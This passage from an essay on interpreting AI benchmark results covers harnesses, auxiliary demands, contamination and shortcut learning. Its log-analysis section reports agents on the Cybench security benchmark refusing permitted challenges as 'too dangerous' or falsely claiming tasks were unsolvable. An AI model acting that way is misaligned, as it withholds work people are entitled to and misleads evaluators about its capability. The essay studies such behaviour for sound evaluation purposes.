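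The 50% figure describes success across many tasks, and a user's chance on one particular task may be close to 0 or to 1. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The online magazine Aigazine's description of the figure as a coin-flip chance of finishing the job is therefore misleading. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 is also imprecise, with an interval of just under 2 hours to over 20, according to Aigazine.

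METR's later figures for Opus 4.5 show how much scores depend on how they are measured. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and the model's 50% horizon became 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) wrote that revising the tasks had highlighted how important it is to define the range of tasks a measurement is about.

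A score also depends on how human performance is measured. METR bases most of its task lengths on how long the task took people who finished it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double across model generations changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single model's figure.

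Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, such as the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, are also hard to estimate precisely, because a slight change in the success rate can change them a lot.

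Newer models have strained the method further. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and about an hour for 80%, before the correction lowered the 50% figure to roughly 12 hours. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Horizons from the old and new task sets are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

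### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built the benchmark and tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. It published both results on the day OpenAI launched the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter harness. Each is the best result from six levels of reasoning effort:

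| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps from one action to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it also keeps the private reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses a long history into a summary.

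Effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the adapter. Any claim about how reasoning effort affects Astra therefore has to name the harness, and a formula like Jo and Wilson's, which adds a separate shift for each condition, would need an extra term for the combination of effort and harness. Low effort did worse than none, which may be partly chance because ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the harnesses, which is more than 35 points at every level of effort.

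OpenAI had published a similar experiment about five weeks earlier. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI didn't publish a score for either change alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

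Sol could play better than its first score suggested, so OpenAI was partly right to conclude that much of its confusion was not inherent to the model. But Sol also did badly when it had to rely on its own notes, and that too is a fact about Sol. ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model plays under that condition. It expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, to be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

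Another reason ARC Prize kept its harness plain is that a carefully built one can contain its makers' knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because it handles memory in general and contains no strategies for particular games.

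OpenAI and ARC Prize interpreted Astra's results differently. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. Its table listed that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with two changed settings, which it said better matched real use and did not specifically target the benchmark. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies and the adapter result as a separate measure of how well a model does with its developer's own memory features, and it now reports both. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that it was AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world isn't.

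The comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% against 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had printed it too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like figures. But its headline makes the opposite mistake by crediting the harness alone, when the score came from Astra and the harness together. Sol had the same two settings in OpenAI's July test and still reached only 38.3%. Sol's test used different games from those in Astra's 99.9% result, but a harness that could produce that score by itself would hardly have left Sol so far behind.

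### Claims about models and claims about systems

A good objection to separating the model from its surroundings is that people don't use a bare network. They use ChatGPT, a coding assistant, or a robot with control software, and they want to know how well the whole system works. OpenAI makes this argument when it recommends that people compare models with the settings its own products use. The company has a stake in how models are compared, but a buyer might well agree.

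A robotics experiment supports the objection. Researchers at Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with a pair of robotic arms. According to Laurente-Ticong, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version, while the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts with each version is a small sample, but a factory manager who looked only for a better model would have missed a cheaper way to improve the results.

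In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) define the evaluation of systems that act over time as a judgement about system-level performance. They also point out that the scoring limits what we can conclude from the result. If an evaluator records everything a coding agent does but marks only whether the final program works, the score doesn't measure whether the agent noticed and repaired its mistakes.

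The objection is right about what most users need, but accepting it makes the first error more tempting, because the score is usually still reported under the model's name. "Astra scores 99.9%" sounds like a claim about Astra alone. A claim about the system has to specify that Astra was run on these games at high effort, with its earlier reasoning preserved and its history summarised. TNW observes that OpenAI tested an assembled system but sells a model. A developer who buys access to Astra and connects it to software that discards its earlier reasoning is not getting the system that was tested.

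How easily others can rebuild the system matters too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW describes its features as documented and available to any developer. Both descriptions may be fair, because any customer can turn the features on for an OpenAI model, but a rival can't attach them to its own model and has to build an equivalent.

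Some rivals may have done so. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with that model's official score of 30.16%. The vendor is reporting on its own product and may not have used the same games as ARC Prize did for the official score. If the claim holds up, Astra's clear lead over Opus 5 under the Standard harness is weak evidence of which model a customer with a good harness should buy.

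Claims about the model alone are still necessary, for instance when a regulator wants to know what others could build with it. No single test can support such claims, because even the minimal Standard harness is only one possible harness. They need results that hold across different test conditions. "Astra is better than Sol at these games" comes close to meeting that standard. Astra is far ahead under the Standard harness, and OpenAI's July result for Sol suggests that Astra stays ahead when both models keep their reasoning. "Astra has mastered these games" does not meet the standard, because it is true under only one of the two harnesses.

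### The assumption that results transfer

Even when a score is reported with all its conditions, it describes performance on a test, and people want to know about a broader capability. Inferring that capability from the score requires what *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) calls the *transferability assumption*, which holds that performance on a benchmark justifies a conclusion about the wider capability the benchmark stands for. For ARC-AGI-3, this means concluding that a system that plays unfamiliar puzzle games efficiently also learns efficiently in unfamiliar situations generally.

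He uses the term *context blindness* for one common way the assumption can fail unnoticed. If a benchmark never varies the context, it can't distinguish general competence from skill at that kind of task, because both produce the same score. For example, the hand-crafted harness for Opus 4.6 looked excellent until someone tried it on another game.

Kalaitzidis also argues, more broadly, that as developers train systems to do well on benchmarks, the field gradually redefines the capability as whatever the benchmarks detect and can no longer see what is missing. His argument is mostly conceptual, and its main worked example is a single research proposal. But he says it would count against his claim if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed around the mechanism that a capability requires. Researchers can therefore check whether benchmark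 results transfer to new conditions, and METR's work shows that the answer can be mixed.

METR compared time horizons across several domains and found that they grew exponentially in other domains, as they did in software, but differed in length. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. Its November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

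OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern. By October 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That spring, METR had estimated a leading model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats such gaps as proof that the charts mislead people about what AI can do at work.

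However, the two sets of figures measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Much of a researcher's day depends on earlier conversations and on code she already knows, so an agent without this background may fail at a job that takes her an hour. METR's figure can therefore be accurate for its own tasks but a poor guide to hers.

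## What a failed test shows

An agent that fails at a researcher's job because nobody gave it the background might succeed after a briefing. Someone who concludes from the failure that the agent can't do such work commits both errors. They treat a result obtained without the background as a measure of the agent's inherent capability, and they blame inability for a failure caused by missing information.

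Many other things can cause a failure. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 invoices, asks for the total, and marks the answer wrong. The model may be unable to add that many numbers reliably. Or the test may have required an unusual data format that the model got wrong. That format requirement is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires beyond the capability the evaluator wants to measure. The instructions may not have said whether to include tax. The harness may have lacked a spreadsheet program that the task assumes, or cut off the reply before the model reached the total. The answer key may be wrong. The evaluator may have asked for the total straight away, when the model would have got it right by writing out a running sum. In that case the *elicitation*, the effort to get a system to show what it can do, was too weak. The model may also not have tried to succeed.

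### How far a failure should lower an estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. She can picture 200 models, 100 with it and 100 without. An awkward answer format makes 40 of the capable models fail her test. Ninety-five of the incapable models also fail, and the other five pass by guessing. Capable models account for 40 of the 135 failures, so a model that fails still has about a 30% chance of being capable.

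The general formula is:

P(capable | failure) = c·f₁ / (c·f₁ + (1 − c)·f₀)

Here c is the prior probability that the model is capable, f₁ is how often capable models fail the test, and f₀ is how often incapable models do.

If the evaluator corrects the format so that only five of the capable models fail, there are 100 failures in total, and a model that fails now has a 5% chance of being capable. The model itself hasn't changed, and a reader who learns only that it failed can't tell which of the two figures applies.

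Repeating the badly formatted test is no substitute for fixing it. If the same 40 capable models fail every time because of the format, and about 90 of the incapable models also fail a second test, the chance that a model failing both tests is capable will still be about 31%. A second failure would lower that chance to 15% only if each capable model had an independent 40% chance of failing each test because of the format.

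### Auxiliary demands in small models

Developmental psychologists have long worried about auxiliary demands, because young children often fail a test for reasons unrelated to what it measures, such as misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hold back weaker language models more than stronger ones, as they do younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank distinguish demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories adds a demand even if the arithmetic stays the same.

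They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and measured each capability in two ways. For grammar, the less demanding way was to compare the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding way was to ask the model which sentence was more grammatical and have it answer "1" or "2". For word prediction, they read off the probability that the model gave to a passage's last word, and separately asked the model to predict that word.

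They also tested two kinds of reasoning, comparing which fixed answer a model preferred with the answer it wrote. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first.

Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the difference, which Hu and Frank call the *demand gap*, tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for word prediction, reasoning by analogy and, narrowly, grammar, but not for problems like the one about the coat. The Pythia family of models was an exception, or close to one, on three of the four tests, where its gap stayed fairly flat. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of a single model, OLMo 7B, taken during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its capabilities earlier.

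The grammar and word-prediction results are the stronger evidence. On a reasoning problem, a model with no relevant knowledge may still rank the right answer first on a short list by luck, but it will hardly ever write that answer without the list. Guessing alone could therefore produce a gap between the two methods in weak models. It can't in the grammar tests, because both methods offer two options.

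The problem still affects larger models, because newer tests bring new demands. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol at first had to play the ARC-AGI-3 games without access to its earlier reasoning.

### Giving models the practice that people get

Comparisons with people can make a failure look more revealing than it is. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Lakretz and colleagues tested eight language models on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The dogs that the boy feeds are asleep", "feeds" has to agree with "boy" and "are" with "dogs". The models were nearly perfect, and better than people, when the inner subject and verb were close together. When three more words separated them, as in "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are asleep", the models did worse than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that language models process grammar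 in a more brittle way than humans do.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how Lampinen re-examined this result in 2023. The human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt to give the models a comparable introduction. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few examples are probably not enough to teach a model English grammar, so it is more likely that they made the task clear.

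Millière and Rathkopf see the original comparison as an example of *anthropocentric bias*, roughly the habit of judging language models by human standards without justifying those standards. They divide it into two kinds. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of it. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is assuming that a model's way of solving a problem can't be general if it differs from the human way. On their view, a model that adds by a reliable but unfamiliar procedure is competent at addition, but one that looks up stored sums is not, because it can't handle sums it hasn't stored.

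Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers doubt a language model's successes far more readily than its failures. They suspect this is because researchers sensibly want to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting models with human qualities on thin evidence.

Researchers also describe two causes of failure that do not come from a test's extra demands. One is too little computation. An experimental model that can repeat its internal processing had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The other cause is interference inside the network. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, developed a general method, but answers they had memorised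 earlier continued to cause errors on new sums until further training removed those answers.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started an argument about what a series of failures by reasoning models meant. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and the team tested them on puzzles whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

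Accuracy fell to almost nothing once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Models mostly failed this puzzle from three pairs upwards, although three pairs need only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model also began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

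Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. His most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original test had marked models wrong for not solving an impossible puzzle. He also argued that models were reaching their output limit or cutting their answers short. One output included "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here" in the middle of a Tower of Hanoi solution. When he instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, he reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be statistically firm.

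In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The remaining results still need explaining, because the models had already failed on the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which is solvable.

The limit on output doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures at eight disks either. A list of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, or 4% of the budget, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write and stop early. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list better than an illegal move near the beginning. A model that cuts its reasoning short might also make early mistakes, which would fit the decline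 in reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues observed, but neither paper tests this.

Long answers may fail because small mistakes accumulate. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. But a constant rate of mistakes doesn't fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. If that means 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it makes a mistake on about 0.17% of moves. At that rate, only about 15% of its ten-disk attempts would go wrong within the first 100 moves, but Shojaee and colleagues report that most did.

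The team tested two other explanations. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, which could derail a long solution. When the team made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it still collapsed on every puzzle, and it did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it chose tokens partly at random. The team also put the solution method into the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but this didn't help. Critics objected that models already know the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no meaningful improvement.

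Lawsen's result with programs is compatible with all of this. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi requires knowing the method, while listing the moves requires carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses such a program to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a maths exam, and add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. So the two papers disagree partly about whether the capability in question is finding a solution method, in which case listing the moves is an auxiliary demand, or following a long procedure unaided, which is what listing the moves tests.

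The evidence shows only that these models, from early 2025 or before, could not reliably write out a few hundred steps of a known procedure, and that neither the output limit nor random token choice was the main reason. It does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that models did worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi because larger examples of River Crossing are rare on the web. If they are right, the models failed at River Crossing because they had seen few such examples in training.

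### What makes an excuse testable

If an evaluator can always blame a failure on the format, the tools or the prompt, then no failure can refute a claim that a model has a capability. For example, a company could say its model is capable of medical diagnosis and blame every wrong diagnosis on poor prompting.

On Millière and Rathkopf's account, something counts as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the capability being tested. An evaluator can test the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether scores rise. The second depends on how the capability is defined, and the evaluator should settle that definition before seeing the results. Otherwise a company could narrow its definition of "diagnosis" after each failure to exclude whatever the model got wrong.

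Removing a demand from a test must not give away the answer. One way to check is to make the same change when testing a system known to lack the capability. If that system's score rises just as much, the change has supplied the capability rather than revealed it.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute in which these checks matter. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat people at letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees how one string changes and has to change another the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did much worse. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models did badly without tools. People also have to keep track of positions, but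 they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

This excuse can be tested. If it is right, a model with a reliable tool for counting should do much better on the shuffled alphabet, and a model without one should also struggle with other tasks that involve counting positions. If a model can count the positions correctly and still gets the analogies wrong, the excuse is wrong and Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion becomes more plausible. Shojaee and colleagues refuted an excuse this way in their experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The model's collapse persisted without random token choice, so random token choice could not be the main cause.

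A valid excuse for a failed test does not show that the model is capable. Suppose the answer format is so bad that capable models fail as often as incapable ones. A failure is then not evidence either way, so an evaluator who began with a 50% estimate that the model is capable should keep it at 50%. The company with the diagnostic model needs correct diagnoses to support its claim, however well it explains the wrong ones.

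### Reading logs to find the cause

When an AI agent works on a task over many steps, the harness can keep a log of its messages, tool use and errors. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, explains how to search such logs for the causes of a result. An error such as "command not found" suggests a missing tool. A run that ends exactly at the token limit may have needed more tokens. If an agent solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, the easy ones may be faulty. The guide recommends dealing with problems in the environment first, because they can distort any measurement of the agent.

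Its main example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the logs, they found that agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only some of these cases, so the researchers had a language model sort the logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples, the model's labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time.

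A model that refuses a hacking challenge might have solved it or failed it had it tried, so the refusals don't show whether the models were good at hacking. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that they were poor at it. To measure their ability, an evaluator has to rerun the refused challenges under conditions in which the models attempt them. Dubois and colleagues suggest such reruns as one use of their results.

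Interpreting a log can also require checking the task. Some agents abandoned a challenge, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. When an agent gave up because it claimed the challenge was unsolvable, the researchers counted that as an indirect refusal. This is reasonable if someone has confirmed that the challenge has a solution and that its software works. But River Crossing with six pairs has no solution, so a model that called it unsolvable would have been right.

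### Lower bounds, upper bounds and safety

A success is usually stronger evidence about capability than a failure. In the example with the awkward format, 60 capable models and five incapable ones pass, so a pass raises the chance of capability from 50% to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. Also, if having a capability means being able to succeed under some suitable conditions, one genuine success establishes it, whereas a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions of that test.

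Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this in terms of bounds. A success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, provided that the success did not come from luck or a leaked answer, but a failure does not set an upper bound, because better prompts, tools or further training might produce a success. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a security benchmark. (A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets a program write more data than the memory set aside for it can hold.) After a project called Naptime built better software around the same model, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

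A long run of failures puts an upper limit on a system's success rate, but only with the harness, prompt and budget used in the test. A safety claim usually has to cover conditions that nobody has tried, including tools that people build after the model's release.

This matters for *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these arguments often depend on the assumption that a model can't do harm with a capability it didn't show in tests. If a safety case had relied on GPT-4 Turbo's 5% result, new software would have undermined it without any change to the model.

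Barnett and Thiergart regard the lack of upper bounds as a fundamental limit on testing behaviour, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out everything a model can do. That seems right for open-ended claims about what a model could ever do, but too pessimistic for narrower ones. A failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test rarely misses it, as when the corrected format left only a 5% chance. Evaluators can estimate how often a test misses a capability by giving it to systems known to have that capability. They cannot do this for capabilities that no known system has, which include some of the most worrying ones.

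The standard of proof also depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators studying misuse by people could in principle reach a useful conclusion without finding everything a model can do, because they only need to draw out its capabilities better than attackers can. Evaluators could have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. Being better than human attackers is not enough when the danger is a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because the system might use capabilities that no evaluator discovered.

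Developers have sometimes had to act without an upper bound on what a model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

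## What a passed test shows

Correct diagnoses would support the company's claim far better than excuses for wrong ones. But a model can answer correctly without using the capability that testers want to measure. It may have seen the question during training, responded to a superficial cue that accompanies the right answer, or exploited a flaw in the scoring. It may also have used a sound method that the testers did not expect. Someone who concludes from the pass alone that the model used the expected method makes the second error.

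### How much a pass should raise an estimate

An evaluator again thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, so she pictures 100 models with it and 100 without. Ninety of the capable models pass her test. The questions have been online for years, so 60 of the incapable models also pass by recalling the answers. Of the 150 models that pass, 90 are capable, so a pass raises the chance of capability only from 50% to 60%. If she writes new questions that only 10 of the incapable models can answer well enough to pass, 90 of the 100 models that pass are capable, and a pass raises the chance to 90%.

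The formula mirrors the one for failures:

P(capable | pass) = c·s₁ / (c·s₁ + (1 − c)·s₀)

As before, c is the prior probability, s₁ is how often capable models pass, and s₀ is how often incapable models pass. Lowering s₀ helps the evaluator most, because even if all 100 capable models had passed the old test, a model that passed would have only a 62.5% chance of being capable.

On the old test, a failure is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a pass. Fifty models fail and ten of those are capable, so a failure lowers the chance that a model is capable from 50% to 20%. A pass is usually the stronger evidence, but not when incapable models pass easily.

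Evaluators seldom know s₀. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) that OpenAI had published nothing about the training data of its most advanced models, so outsiders couldn't check whether the data included a benchmark's questions.

### Questions the model has met before

Researchers call it *data contamination* when test questions get into a model's training data. Mitchell said in a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, that this seems to happen rather often. She added that a model that hasn't seen the exact question may still piece together an answer from similar questions and answers, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls *approximate retrieval*.

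Evaluators can check for recall by changing a question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned the grade-school problems of GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. These changes should lower a model's score if it recalls answers but not if it calculates them. They reported that models did worse with new numbers, and much worse when a problem also contained an irrelevant detail with a number in it. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0% with the added details. They concluded that the models were matching patterns and not really reasoning.

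That conclusion is also an inference from an outcome to its cause, and two studies from 2026 challenge it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 openly available models with a statistical method that accounts for differences between questions. It finds that the reported drops are often statistically weak and come partly from biases in the dataset, although it also identifies some specific ways models fail.

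*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* focuses on the irrelevant details. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released those questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write similar ones, 945 of which were usable. At first they saw almost the same drop in accuracy as in the original study. But many of the added details weren't clearly irrelevant. One problem about basketball scores added that three baskets had later turned out to be worth two points, not three, so a sensible reader would change the total. A second model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the details as truly irrelevant. One example was a discount for buying at least 50 anchors when the customer wants fewer. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

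The GPT-4o in this rerun was the version from August 2024, so progress since the original study can't explain the difference. A more serious worry is that the language model that chose which problems to keep may have favoured details that language models find easy to ignore. A different model kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, but the two models might share blind spots. With 117 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. Even so, these models passed a test that a system relying on recalled answers should have struggled with, although the result covers only grade-school arithmetic.

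### Right answers from superficial cues

The best-known example of passing a test by using a superficial cue is a horse called Clever Hans. In 1904 many German scientists believed that Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers with his hoof even when his trainer was away. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners' expressions changed slightly when Hans reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping when he saw the change.

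Machine-learning researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Mitchell's 2024 essay describes a system that classified skin tumours in photographs partly by whether the photographs included a ruler, since those of malignant tumours were more likely to include one. Another system did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another by learning which keywords tended to accompany each answer.

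Shortcuts are harder to spot in newer models, which may find subtler ones. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for them using 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a set built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave three models the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code for each colour, and asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it could run code, compared with 73% for people who saw the grids as pictures.

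The researchers then classified the rules by hand. For about 27% of o3's correct answers, the stated rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colour with the second-smallest code number among those that occur least often. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but swapping the codes of two colours could change the result of Claude's rule without changing which colour is in the middle.

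The comparison with people is less certain than it looks, because about 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had come from unintended rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. A model's stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the models' answers more than 90% of the time, but a model could reach an answer one way and then state a different rule that fits it. Claude's odd rule is therefore strong evidence that a rule unrelated to the concept can pass the test, but weaker evidence that Claude followed that rule.

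More test grids make it harder for a wrong rule to pass. Suppose a wrong rule gives the right answer on 80% of grids, while a model with the right rule gets 2% of them wrong. If the evaluator starts by assuming a 50% chance that the model has the right rule, one correct grid raises that chance only to 55%. Ten correct grids out of ten raise it to 88%, if the successes are independent, because the wrong rule would get all ten right only 11% of the time.

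Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues built such a test in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026). They wrote software that generates new puzzles, reviewed 1,600 of them by hand, and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of three. Using new puzzles also avoids contamination, which the team couldn't rule out for the original set because it has been public since 2023. They tested only openly available models. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

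If a model always knew either the whole rule or nothing, and applied the rule without mistakes, its two scores would be the same. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these extremes, so the models often used a method that worked on some grids but not others. That method could have been a wrong rule that sometimes gives the same answer as the right one, or the right rule applied unreliably. The scores don't distinguish between the two.

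### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

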